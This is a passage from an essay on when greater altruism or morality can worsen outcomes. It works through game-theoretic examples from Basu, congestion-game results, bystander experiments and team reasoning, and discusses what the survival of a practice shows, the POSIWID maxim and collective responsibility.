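Growing concern for the bystander makes the bystander worse off before it can make them better off. Suppose each player multiplies the bystander's earnings by some weight and adds the result to their own. If the weight is below 1/2, the players stay at (B, B). Between 1/2 and 9/8, the only equilibrium is (C, C), which is worse for the bystander. Above 9/8, (A, A) is an equilibrium too, but (C, C) remains one until the weight exceeds 4⅓, so players already there have no reason to leave until then.

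Whom the players care about also matters. The first player to move to C ignores the 24 dollars that this costs the other player. If both players cared equally about all three people, neither would leave (B, B), because doing so would lower the total from 214 to 192 dollars. The bystander would keep 6 dollars, and (A, A) would also be an equilibrium. The curse is a loss only by a standard that gives priority to the poor. Moving from (B, B) to (C, C) gives each player 2 dollars more and the bystander 2 dollars less, so the total rises.

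Basu gives another example for people who care about everyone equally. Ten rich players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10 without talking. If all choose the same number, each gets 99 dollars for the number 2 and 100 for any other. Otherwise they get nothing. A bystander gets 11 dollars if all choose 2, nothing if all choose 9, and 1 dollar in every other case. Selfish players will probably all choose 2, because it is the only number that stands out to them. Players who care about everyone equally want the largest total, including the bystander's earnings. That total is 1,000 dollars if they match on 9 and 1,001 if they match on any other number. Now 9 stands out, and if they all choose it, the bystander gets nothing instead of 11 dollars. The prediction that they will choose 9 depends on a guess about psychology, since the players can also see what makes up each total and might still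 notice that 2 is special.

Both games are invented, and Basu leaves open how often anything like them occurs. But they prove that more concern for someone can leave that person worse off.

### When only some people care

In real populations, some people care about bystanders and others do not. Mohanty and Roy (2024), in *Individual versus group morality*, study what happens as the share who care grows. They begin with a smaller game of Basu's, in which each player has two options, and match people from a large population in pairs. The bystander gets 4 if neither player is moral and 8 if both are. If only one is moral, the bystander gets 2 or 4, depending on which role that player has. (One sentence in the article gives 2 for two moral players, but this contradicts both its formula and its introduction.) If a fraction *m* of the population is moral, the bystander's expected payoff is

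8*m*² + 2*m*(1 − *m*) + 4*m*(1 − *m*) + 4(1 − *m*)² = 4 − 2*m* + 6*m*².

As more people become moral, the payoff falls slightly, from 4 to about 3.83 when one person in six is moral. It returns to 4 when one in three is, and reaches 8 when everybody is. A campaign to make people more caring would do lasting harm here only if it stopped before one person in three was moral.

In that game, players know whether their partner is moral. Mohanty and Roy also look for cases in which increasing the number of moral people does harm only because nobody can tell who is moral. Suppose two people can help a bystander by following an ambitious plan or a modest one. The bystander gets 10 if both follow the ambitious plan, 6 if both follow the modest one, and nothing if their plans differ. Selfish people choose the modest plan because it is slightly easier. If 30% of potential partners will choose the ambitious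 plan, choosing it gives the bystander 3 on average, while choosing the modest plan gives 4.2. The bystander would therefore want a helper to choose the modest plan.

A helper who values the bystander's payoff in proportion to its size will agree. But some people may value a great success disproportionately more than a moderate one. If a helper values each payoff at its cube, the ambitious plan is worth 300 on average and the modest one about 151, so the helper takes a risk that the bystander would rather avoid. If all moral people value payoffs this way, raising their share from 30% to 35% lowers the bystander's expected payoff from 3.84 to 3.76, because mismatches become more common. Mohanty and Roy prove that, in the class of games they study, private information produces the curse only if moral people value great successes disproportionately in this way. When partners know each other's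 character, a larger share of moral people never hurts the bystander in these games.

### Worse worst cases and better best cases

Computer scientists have studied the effects of altruism across whole classes of games. They measure how bad an equilibrium can be by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If the price of anarchy is 1, every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost.

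*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) examines congestion games, in which players choose resources such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. In a linear congestion game, each additional user of a resource adds the same delay. Every player tries to minimise their own cost plus *a* times everybody else's, where *a* is again an altruism weight. The table shows how far the total cost of an equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible total.

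| | Formula | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1/2 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium in any linear congestion game | (5 + 4*a*)/(2 + *a*) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Bound for the best equilibrium in any such game | 2/(1 + *a*) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Worst equilibrium if everyone picks one road from the same set | 4/(3 + *a*) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Altruism makes the worst case worse in general, although it improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium. An example with shared costs shows how both can happen. Two households share an old boiler that costs 300 a month to run, and they could share a new one that costs 100. The users of each boiler split its cost equally, so if both households use the old one, each pays 150. A selfish household would switch to the new boiler, since it would pay only 100 even as the sole user. The other would soon follow, and each would then pay 50.

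The first household to leave the old boiler would save 50, but the other would have to pay the whole 300, which is 150 more than before. If the households care about each other enough, with an altruism weight above 1/3, neither is willing to leave, so they go on paying 300 between them for what could cost 100. Both using the new boiler is still an equilibrium, because leaving it would be bad for both, but altruism has added a worse equilibrium in which both keep the old one.

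Chen and colleagues give a congestion game in which fully altruistic players reach the limit of 3. Each of three drivers can take their own short route, over one bridge and one lane, or a detour over two other bridges and another lane. Each driver on a bridge adds 2 minutes to the crossing time of everyone using it, and each driver on a lane adds 1. If all take their short routes, each has a bridge and a lane to themselves, and each journey takes 3 minutes. If all take detours, every bridge has two drivers and every lane has one, so each journey takes 9 minutes. If one driver then switches to their short route, they join two others on its bridge and one on its lane, and their journey takes 8 minutes. The switch saves that driver a minute but adds a minute to one other driver's journey, so a selfish driver would make it, but one who cares equally about everyone has no reason to.

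The best equilibrium improves because, as the earlier proof showed, the best pattern is always an equilibrium among people who share an aim. They can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, as Whiff and Poof do.

If everyone picks one road from the same set, altruism removes bad equilibria without adding new ones. Suppose a short road takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes each if two do, while a longer road always takes 25. Two selfish drivers both take the short road, for a total of 40 minutes. If one of them moved to the longer road, that driver would lose 5 minutes and the other would gain 10. A driver with an altruism weight above 1/2 will therefore move, which reduces the total to 35. In games like this one, if no single driver can reduce the total by switching roads, the total is as low as possible. This holds only if the drivers do not choose at random. If two drivers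 with two identical roads each toss a coin, they will end up on the same road half the time, however much they care about each other.

*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) reports earlier findings that altruism also improves the worst case when there are so many drivers that each adds a negligible amount of traffic. In Braess's network, for example, selfish drivers all use the link and every journey takes 2 units of time. If drivers give other people's delays a weight of 1/3, only half of them use the link and the average journey takes 1.625 units. With a weight of 1, none of them use it and the journey time falls to 1.5 units.

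People care more about some others than about the rest. Bilò proves that if people can give different weights to different others, but nobody cares more about anyone else than about themselves, the total delay in the worst equilibrium of a linear congestion game can be 17/3, or about 5.7, times the minimum. That is nearly twice the limit for people who care about everybody equally. If somebody cares more about another person than about themselves, the ratio has no limit.

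Too much concern can even recreate the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two friends each face a loss of 9 units, and each can spare the other that loss by giving up 10. If each gives the other's good 1.2 times as much weight as their own, the sacrifice seems worthwhile, since 1.2 × 9 is 10.8. But when both make it, each loses 10 instead of 9, so their concern for each other leaves them both worse off.

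### Help that changes the person helped

The bystander in Basu's game cannot respond to the players, but people who receive help usually can respond to those who help them. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma, in which one person's willingness to help leads another to do less for themselves. Suppose a man gets 5 units of good if he works and 2 if he does not. His sister can give up 3 units to help him, which adds 4 units to his total if he is not working and 1 if he is.

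A selfish sister never helps, so her brother works. A sister who gives his good a weight of 0.8 will not help him while he works, but if he stops, she values the help at 3.2 units, more than the 3 it costs her. He knows this, so he stops working and gets 6. Together they now have 3 units instead of 5, and even by her own altruistic standard, the sister's payoff falls from 4 to 1.8. She could avoid this by committing in advance to refuse help, but he has good reason not to believe a threat she would regret carrying out. He would also keep working if he cared enough about her to give her losses a weight of more than 1/3.

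The model shows that kindness can have this effect, but the evidence on cash aid contradicts the common assumption that aid to the poor usually does. In 2017, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues re-examined seven randomised trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic sign that the money made people work less. In the model, the sister's help is worth much to her brother only if he gives up work, while much real aid is useful to people who keep working.

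### When many people could help

When a single helper is enough, each of several caring people can leave the job to somebody else. Psychologists call people's lower likelihood of helping when others are present the bystander effect. But the person in need only needs somebody to help, and a group could still be more reliable than one person because it contains more potential helpers. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, argues that whether the group is more reliable depends on how many people care.

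Suppose that for people who care, the benefit of someone helping is twice the burden of doing it themselves, and that other people never help. Someone who cares will always help when alone. With two bystanders, a person who cares would rather leave it to the other if the other is likely enough to help. Neither knows whether the other cares, and nothing identifies one of them as the person who should act. If at least half of people care, then in the equilibrium where everyone who cares behaves alike, each bystander helps with probability 1/2. At that probability, those who care gain as much on average by helping as by leaving it to the other. The probability that neither bystander helps is therefore 1/4.

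| Share of people who care | Chance of help from one bystander | Chance of help from two |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 75% |

Once half the population cares, making more people care does not improve the chance that someone with two bystanders gets help, because those who care rely on one another more. Making people care more strongly does improve it. If everybody cared and valued the help at four times what they would give up to provide it, both bystanders would fail to act only one time in sixteen.

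Campos-Mercade tested the idea with 378 people in Hamburg. One, two or three people had 10 euros each, and any of them could pay 3 euros so that a recipient with nothing would get 5. People who had paid when alone were then put into pools and learned how many others in their pool had also paid when alone. When they decided alone again, about 85% paid, whichever pool they were in. In groups, they paid less often when most others in their pool had paid before, because they expected those others to pay again. In groups of two, 69% paid if few others in the pool had paid before, and 52% if most had. In groups of three, the figures were 60% and 40%.

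Whether the recipient did better with one person or with a group of two also depended on how many of the six people in the pool had paid before. When all six had, the recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one person than from a group of two. When only one had, the recipient was 19 points less likely to. The advantage switched from the group to the single person when about five of the six had paid before. In the pools where all six had, recipients did better with groups of three than with groups of two, which does not fit the model's prediction that larger groups of caring people will be less reliable.

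Evidence from outside this experiment is mixed, as the model predicts. In 80 earlier studies of bystanders, a group was more likely to help than one person in 48, and one person was more likely in 32. Single bystanders tended to be more reliable where about 80% or more of people helped when alone. Campos-Mercade warns that this pattern is partly built into the calculation, because the rate at which people help alone enters both sides of the comparison. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports an experiment in which each person gave less often when others were present, but recipients were better off. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of public conflicts in several countries and also found that victims were more likely to get help when more people were present. The bystander effect is therefore a reason to doubt that help increases in proportion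 to the number of concerned people, but it does not show that groups usually fail people who need help.

The opposite failure occurs when too many people help. After the 1988 earthquake in Armenia, donors sent about 5,000 tonnes of drugs and medical supplies, far more than the country needed. According to the World Health Organization, it took 50 people six months to work out what had arrived, and 8% of the drugs had already expired. Relief workers have described similar problems with unrequested clothes and food after many other disasters.

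Some of this comes from ignorance of what people need, but useful gifts can also delay more useful ones. Suppose an airfield can unload ten planes a day, and ten planes of medicine worth 10 units each are waiting. If ten planes of clothes worth 1 unit each also arrive and the crews unload at random, the day's cargo is worth 55 units on average instead of 100. Each donor may be right that people need the clothes, but if the donors cared more, they would send more planes. Money avoids most of the problem, because relief workers can spend it on whatever is missing and it doesn't have to be unloaded.

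### Altruists and moralists

Altruists ask what their own action will do for others. The economists Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, compare them with people who also ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. They call such a person *Homo moralis*. Let π(*x*, *y*) be a person's own payoff from choosing *x* when the other person chooses *y*, and let *k*, between 0 and 1, be the person's degree of morality. A moralist maximises

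(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second, which is Kantian in spirit, is what the person would get if the other made the same choice. The other person's payoff does not appear in the formula. Even so, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a moralist with a degree of 1/2 or more does best to cooperate whatever the other does.

Moralists differ most clearly from altruists in a coordination game. Suppose two people get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Where everyone chooses B, an altruist does too, because switching alone would hurt both people. A moralist compares B, which is worth 1, with A, which is worth 2*k*, and chooses A if *k* is above 1/2. (Alger and Weibull put this threshold at 1/3, but their formula gives 1/2.) If everyone is such a moralist, they all choose A and get 2 each instead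 of 1. But a single such moralist among people who choose B gets nothing, and so does every partner. Alger and Weibull remark that the local people would much prefer a selfish visitor.

Moralists would also do better than altruists in Basu's game. Suppose each player still adds the bystander's earnings to their own, but also gives some weight, called their degree of morality, to what would happen if both chose alike. Both choosing A is worth 122, compared with 110 if both choose B or both choose C. A degree of morality only slightly above 1/7 makes (A, A) the only equilibrium, so the bystander gets 20.

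Alger and Weibull argue that moralists have another advantage in large groups, because they will still contribute to public goods and avoid polluting when their own effect is negligible, while altruists will behave much like selfish people. This is right when one person's action makes no difference, as when someone joins a revolt that has no chance of reaching the numbers it needs. But small effects on many people can add up. If a contribution costs 1 unit and gives a million people 0.00001 units each, it does 10 units of good, and an altruist who gives others' benefits a weight above 1/10 will make it. In Alger and Weibull's own model of a public good, altruists who count the benefit to every member contribute exactly as much as moralists with the same weight.

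Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is a poor guide when people need to do different things. If one helper is enough, the question leads everybody to help, which is reliable but wasteful. It could still produce better results than ordinary generosity after a disaster, since a donor who imagines everyone sending clothes may decide to send money. It is uncertain how many people reason this way. Alger and Weibull's argument that evolution favours moralists is theoretical, and it relies on people often meeting others who share their preferences.

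Whether more altruism helps depends on whether one person's unselfish act benefits the group when the others keep behaving as they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating increases the players' combined benefit whatever the other player does, so enough concern brings both players to the better result. In the boiler example, both households would be better off if both changed, but the first to change would hurt the other, so the more they care about each other, the less willing either is to go first.

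## What does the survival of a practice show?

The two households could go on running the old boiler for twenty years, each keeping it only to spare the other a higher bill. The boiler has no hidden merit and nobody profits from it, though a visitor who learned how long it had been kept might suppose one or the other. People often reason about institutions in the same way. Some conclude that a practice that has lasted must do some good, and others that a system that keeps doing harm must be intended to do it.

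### Explaining a practice by its benefits

Social scientists who explain a practice by the good it does are giving a functional explanation. Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), sets out what such an explanation has to show. An effect explains a practice in this way only if:

- the practice produces the effect;
- the effect benefits some group;
- the people who follow the practice do not intend the effect;
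- the group does not recognise that the practice produces it;
- the effect keeps the practice going by way of the group.

Suppose some bakers in a town start work at three in the morning and others at five, out of habit. Early bread attracts more customers, so the late starters gradually go out of business, and new bakers copy the ones who remain. The early start has lasted because it brings in customers, even if no baker has noticed this. Elster accepts explanations of this kind because competition provides the feedback through which a practice's benefits help keep it going.

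He complains that most writers show only that a practice has a benefit and assume the feedback exists. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of annotated seminar notes from the University of Wisconsin, illustrates the gap with the claim that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Even if this is true, it does not by itself explain why children eat breakfast. It would do so only if doing well at school somehow led families to keep serving breakfast.

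A benefit can also accompany a practice without explaining it. In *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory*, Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne. Poor people in the ancient world often accepted their rulers' dominance, mainly where inequality was severe and the rulers had most to gain from their acceptance. Veyne thought that people facing extreme inequality came to accept it on their own, as Aesop's fox decided he did not want the grapes he could not reach. If Veyne was right, severe inequality explains both why the poor submitted and why their submission was useful to the rulers.

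Writers who assume the feedback exists can find a benefit almost anywhere. If a law helps factory owners this year, a Marxist can say that it exists to serve capital. If it hurts them, the same Marxist can say that it protects them from revolution in the long run. Elster objects that a writer can fit the theory to nearly any law by changing the period or the group that is supposed to benefit.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, replied that we can know that an effect explains a practice before we know how. In *Marxism and functional explanation*, he imagines an industry in which small workshops give way to large factories. If workshops grow when growth would make production cheaper, and not otherwise, it is reasonable to think they grow because of the savings. Managers may have planned the change, or the smaller firms may have failed, but we don't need to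 know which to draw this conclusion. Before anyone knew about natural selection, people could likewise have rightly believed that giraffes had long necks because these helped them feed.

Cohen's account also avoids explaining a cause by something that happens after it. The savings come only after the factories have grown, but Cohen explains the growth by the earlier fact that growth in this industry would bring savings.

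Elster came to think the argument was hard to fault in principle, but he still had practical objections. Cohen's method needs many cases to compare, and some of the changes that interested Marx, such as the rise of capitalism, have happened only once. A researcher's time is usually better spent looking for the mechanism than for more cases. Elster also doubted that social scientists could rely on a general appeal to selection, as biologists do, because the conditions institutions must fit usually change faster than the institutions can adapt.

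Cohen seems right that we can have evidence for an explanation before we know the mechanism. But the evidence he has in mind is a pattern in which the practice appears where it would bring the benefit and is missing where it would not. The survival of a single practice is not such a pattern, so neither Cohen nor Elster supports inferring a benefit from survival alone. Even a successful functional explanation shows only that the practice benefits somebody, as slavery benefited slave owners for thousands of years.

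### The same feedback with a harmful effect

Elster's feedback condition does not require the effect to be good. Suppose farmers in a valley spray their crops against insects. The spray also kills the wasps that used to eat the insects, so there are more insects the next year and the farmers have to spray again. They neither intend to kill the wasps nor realise that they have. The loss of the wasps meets all of Elster's conditions except the one requiring a benefit, because it harms the farmers.

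In the next valley, farmers have always left their hedges standing. The hedges shelter wasps that protect the harvest, and because the harvests are good, nobody needs the extra land that clearing them would provide. This practice meets all the conditions. Someone who knew only that both practices had lasted for thirty years could not tell which one did good.

Stopping a practice for a while may not reveal whether it helps, either. Suppose insects take 20% of the crop when everyone sprays, 50% when nobody sprays and there are no wasps, and 10% when nobody sprays and the wasps have returned. If the wasps need several years to recover and the valley's farmers stop spraying for only one summer, their losses will rise from 20% to 50%. They will probably conclude that spraying was protecting them, although in the long run it doubles their losses.

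A practice can also last because of the harm it does, through punishment, poverty, self-confirming beliefs or proofs of loyalty that require sacrifice. Survival is therefore evidence of benefit only to the extent that useful practices last better than harmful ones. Suppose that half of all new practices are useful and the rest harmful, and that a useful one has a 90% chance of surviving each generation. If a harmful one has a 70% chance, 78% of the practices that survive five generations are useful. If harmful practices survive equally well, the figure is still 50%, so survival is no evidence either way. If harmful practices have a 95% chance because people find them harder to leave, only 43% of the survivors are useful, so long survival is slight evidence of harm.

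### The case for deference

Defenders of tradition can accept this arithmetic and still argue that useful practices usually last longer. In his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke wrote that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". Many people have run an old institution through many crises, and they have had time to mend its faults. A reformer has only an argument to support a new plan, and may be unable to restore what the plan destroys.

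In his later work, Hayek argued that customs and moral rules, like prices, can carry knowledge that no single person has. His explanation was that groups tried different rules, often for bad reasons or none, and those whose rules happened to suit their circumstances prospered, grew and attracted imitators. People can therefore benefit from a rule they cannot explain, so their failure to justify it is a poor reason to drop it.

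People in Mexico and Central America, for example, have long cooked maize with lime or wood ash, which makes the niacin in the grain available to the body. Europeans adopted the crop without the treatment. Pellagra, a sometimes fatal disease caused by lack of niacin, then became common among poor people who ate little but maize, in northern Italy and later in the American South. Cooks who used lime or ash did not know about niacin, and one who stopped would have noticed nothing wrong for months.

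The comparison between people who kept the treatment and people who did not makes this case convincing. In 1974 Solomon Katz and colleagues added evidence from a survey of 51 societies in the Americas. Those that grew and ate a lot of maize tended to be the ones that treated it this way. Cohen thought this kind of pattern could support an explanation, and here chemists can also supply the mechanism.

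Hayek's argument is weaker for practices without such evidence. It requires that groups followed different rules under similar conditions, that they did better or worse because of those rules, and that there was enough time for the better rules to spread. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated from records of warfare in New Guinea that a custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the extinction of groups without it. Customs can spread much faster by imitation, but people may copy a successful neighbour's useless habits along with the useful ones. A rule may also help a group do well by harming outsiders or burdening some of the group's own members.

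To defend a particular old practice, it would help to know how similar communities have fared without it, including how those that gave it up were doing several years later. It would also help to know whether people keep to the practice when they are free to stop, and whether the people it burdens also benefit from it.

Where nobody can find this out, G. K. Chesterton's more modest advice still has some value. He said that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should not remove it until he can say why somebody put it there. This rule protects useful practices from hasty reformers, but knowing the reason for a practice does not always justify it. Farmers who spray can say that insects would otherwise ruin the crop, but this is true only because they have been spraying.

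### The purpose of a system

People who distrust institutions often draw the opposite conclusion from survival, and quote the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, who used it in a 1979 book and again in a 2001 lecture in Spain, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). Beer thought that what a system does was a better starting point for understanding it than anybody's good intentions. He jokingly gave the example of the small train he had to take to a main railway station forty miles from his home. It was noisy and had no smoking carriage, so he concluded that its purpose was to prevent him from working or smoking on the way. Beer admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported his view that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system.

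Scott Alexander criticised the maxim in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he argued, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses would include emitting carbon dioxide. A hospital can fail to cure some patients because cancer is hard to cure, and buses can have side effects that nobody wants. He thought people mostly used the maxim to accuse others of wanting whatever result the accusers liked least.

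Many readers replied that Alexander had misunderstood POSIWID, but they disagreed about what it meant. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he counted about half a dozen interpretations. Three of them matter most here because they imply quite different things about a system that keeps doing harm.

People may mean that those who run the system want the harm. Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) comes close to this when it recommends starting from the assumption that somebody designed a system to produce the results it does. This claim about intention is often false. Alexander points out that a hospital would welcome a cheap way to cure more patients. It would fire anyone who responded to an expected rise in the cure rate to 70% by suggesting that they bring it back down by getting a good doctor to start drinking again.

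One of his readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a similar test, asking whether the system would switch if it could do the good without the bad. Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty. Suppose a charity could help just as many people without paying its director. The board and the donors might gladly agree while the director refused, so there would be no single answer for the charity. The test works better on individuals. It shows that no commuter in a traffic jam wants the jam, but it can also reveal that people who profit from a harm and block every cheap remedy do want that harm.

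**Incentives.** A more plausible reading is that the harm comes from what the system rewards and punishes, regardless of what anyone wants. Aashish Reddy defends a version of this in *Come On Scott Alexander...*, a reply to Alexander. He agrees that the maxim is misleading about hospitals and armies, which face hard problems or powerful enemies. But a civil service that rewards caution will be slow even if its leaders sincerely want rapid change, and different rewards could make it faster. Reddy says that individuals have goals and systems have purposes, and that we can infer a system's purpose from its structure, as we infer that wings are for flying.

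Alexander replies that a purpose is a goal, and that it would be clearer to say the civil service aims at change but has bad incentives. This part of the dispute is mostly about the meaning of "purpose". Reddy's comparison with wings raises a more serious problem. Wings are for flying because birds that flew well left more offspring, so the effect helps to explain why wings exist. Reddy suggests that a system's purpose lies in the problems it solves, which justify its continued existence. For this he needs a similar feedback in the civil service, so Elster's complaint applies to him too. The claim that rewarding caution makes officials cautious does not depend on such a feedback.

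People also do not always follow their incentives. Some of Alexander's readers argued that an organisation set up to solve a problem comes to prolong it, because its staff would lose their jobs if the problem disappeared. He asked whether there would be fewer fires if a city abolished its fire department. Firefighters have a financial interest in fires, but few act on it.

The maxim may also be just a prediction that a system will probably go on doing what it has done so far. This is usually a sound guess while conditions stay the same, and it is useful against the habit of treating every failure as an exception. But when conditions change, it becomes important to know what people are trying to do. If a hospital has cured about two-thirds of its patients, it will probably cure about the same share next year. If a better drug appears, only someone who knows that the doctors want to cure patients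 will expect them to use it. Alexander makes the same point about Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out. Someone who knows that it is trying to keep them out can predict that it will question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages.

When a harm persists, we have some reason to expect more of it and a reason to look at the incentives, but only weak evidence that anyone wants the harm.

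### Blame when nobody could have changed the result alone

People can deserve blame for harm they do not want. One of Alexander's readers recalled a joke about a man who got another cat from the shelter each time coyotes ate his last one. His neighbour remarked that he seemed to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man did not want the cats to die, but he knew what would happen and could have kept them indoors. Blame is harder to assign when no single person could have prevented the harm.

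Basu thinks that in some such cases nobody is to blame. He assumes that a person is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have made it good by acting differently. In his game about the two rich players and the poor bystander, he supposes that an outcome is good only if the bystander gets more than 15 dollars. Once both players have settled on C, neither can achieve this alone. Basu concludes that neither is responsible, that there is no innate reason to blame the pair, and that we should regard some collective harms as we regard earthquakes.

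This conclusion depends on where Basu draws the line between good and bad outcomes. Either player could raise the bystander's earnings from 4 dollars to 10 by moving to B, at a personal loss of 26 dollars. The outcome would still not be good by Basu's standard, but a player who cannot prevent a harm may be able to reduce it. Somebody who thinks the poor should have priority could blame both players for not trying.

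But Basu does not want people to accept collective harm as they accept earthquakes. He argues that a law or a public declaration can make an action wrong that was not wrong before, which he calls "conferred morality". He imagines a village of 100 people who must each throw their rubbish into one of two ponds full of fish. The fish in a pond die if two or more people use it. If half the villagers use each pond, all the fish die, and nobody can save any by switching alone. If a law then bans dumping in one pond, chosen arbitrarily, everyone uses the other and the fish in the protected pond survive. The villagers come to regard dumping in the protected pond as wrong as well as illegal.

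By Basu's figures, one villager could dump rubbish in the protected pond without killing any fish, so self-interest alone is not quite enough to sustain the rule. A sense that dumping there is wrong helps because it also restrains a villager whose rubbish would do no damage. Basu thinks something similar has happened with smoking in auditoriums, which he suspects people would now avoid even if it became legal again. He doubts that every rule can gain this moral force, especially one invented for a single situation.

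He also suggests declaring people responsible for collective harms before they are, because the declaration may help to make it true. He compares this to a central bank whose inflation forecast brings about the inflation it predicts, and admits that saying something one knows to be untrue is a small ethical problem. A government can avoid the problem by announcing that dumping will be an offence from now on, without accusing anybody of past wrongdoing. A more serious worry is that people can come to see bad rules as moral in the same way. Villagers who punish anyone for breaking a pointless fast may sincerely believe that eating during it is wrong.

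Christian List and Philip Pettit disagree with Basu about whether a group can be guilty in its own right. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that some groups are agents, because they form judgements and aims and act on them. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and assess them, and controls which it takes. A company with a working board can meet these conditions.

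Part of their argument is that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three directors must decide whether to fit a filter to a factory's waste pipe. They agree that they should fit it if the waste is dangerous and the filter would work, but not otherwise.

| | Is the waste dangerous? | Would the filter work? | Fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
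| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote only on the last question, the company does not fit the filter, even though a majority of its directors accept each of the reasons for fitting it. Every director has voted sensibly, given their own beliefs. But if the company has recorded votes on all three questions, it has accepted that the waste is dangerous and that the filter would work, and still not fitted it. List and Pettit think that a group must be able to notice and correct such inconsistencies to count as an agent. A company that can do this but doesn't can be criticised for it, even though the same criticism does not apply to any of its directors.

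Basu objects that blaming a group means little unless we can divide the blame among its members. But a fine can lead a company to change how its board votes even if no director was at fault. The fine may also fall on employees and shareholders who had no say, so it needs a justification besides the company's guilt. List and Pettit add that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise a company so that it did great harm and nobody had to answer for it.

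The disagreement is narrower than it seems, since commuters in a traffic jam, or Basu's two players, cannot form a joint judgement and are not agents in List and Pettit's sense. Pettit has also argued that holding a loosely organised group responsible can encourage it to become capable of responsibility, much as parents treat a teenager as slightly more responsible than the teenager is. This is close to Basu's conferred morality. The hundred villagers with their two ponds may not have been able to decide anything as a group, but if a court made the village pay for the dead fish, they would have a good reason to set up a council.

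## What changes a bad order?

How a council could save the fish depends on why villagers keep dumping rubbish in the wrong pond. If they decide without considering what would be best for them to do together, the council could ask them to think as a village. If the rules reward dumping there, it could fine anyone who does it. If everyone is waiting for somebody else to switch ponds first, it could arrange for them all to switch on the same day.

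### Asking "what should we do?"

Michael Bacharach imagined two people who must each click on A or B. They get £100 each if both choose A, £1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. This is a Hi-Lo game, like that of Whiff and Poof. Nearly everyone would click on A, but as the philosopher Natalie Gold explains, standard game theory cannot recommend the better option in such games.

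Bacharach and Sugden separately proposed that people often solve such problems by team reasoning. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, from the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quotes Bacharach's definition, in which someone who team reasons works out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team, "then does her part in it". Two farmers in Palanpur who reasoned this way would compare the possible combinations of sowing times, see that sowing early together is best, and both sow early. If each instead looked for the best reply to what the other was doing, they could stay stuck with late sowing even if both cared only about the total. Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* counts Regan, who proposed co-operative utilitarianism, among the philosophers who had the idea earlier.

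A farmer who sows early as a team reasoner will lose his seed if the other farmer sows late. Suppose each farmer has some chance of being a team reasoner and otherwise sows late out of habit. With the figures used earlier, having team reasoners sow early raises the expected total only if that chance is more than one in three. A selfish farmer needs the same confidence that the other will sow early before he risks it himself, so team reasoning does not remove the need for trust, but it can supply a reason for it. If both farmers know that both are team reasoners, they can conclude that both will sow early, whereas they couldn't predict when either would sow if they knew only that both were rational and selfish.

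Teams also need an aim. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) criticises the theory as too general, because one can invent a team aim to justify any Pareto-efficient pattern. The criticism doesn't matter in Bacharach's example, where everyone agrees that £100 is better than £1, but it does when the players want different patterns, since they must then settle the team's aim before any of them can work out their part.

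In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested whether people reason as a team. They asked some subjects to pick an option, others to guess what somebody had picked, and others to match a partner. Suppose the options are three seaside resorts and an industrial port. People who pick for themselves will mostly choose a resort. If people try to match by predicting their partner's inclinations, they will choose the most popular resort. If they reason as a team, they look for the rule that would work best for both, and may choose the port because it is the odd one out. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the rival theory that people predict one another's inclinations. The paper concludes that how people reason depends on the context. People can reason as a team, then, but a reformer can't count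 on it.

### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer (2010) proposed a different change in reasoning, for situations in which people choose how much to contribute. Suppose two farms share a canal, and each gains 1 unit of good for every hour that either farmer spends clearing it. Working *h* hours takes away *h*²/2 units from the farmer who does it. If each farmer takes the other's work as given, both stop after one hour and end up with 1.5 units each. A Kantian optimiser instead asks how long she would like both of them to work. She chooses two hours, and if both farmers work that long, they end up with 2 units each.

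When people differ, they usually disagree about how much everyone should do. Roemer therefore looks for a pattern in which nobody would want to multiply everyone's contribution by the same number, such as by doubling or halving them all. Suppose the second farm is much larger and gains 9 units from each hour of work, while the first still gains 1.

| | Hours, small farm | Hours, large farm | Good for small farm | Good for large farm |
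|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies | 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Kantian optimisation | 4 | 12 | 8 | 72 |

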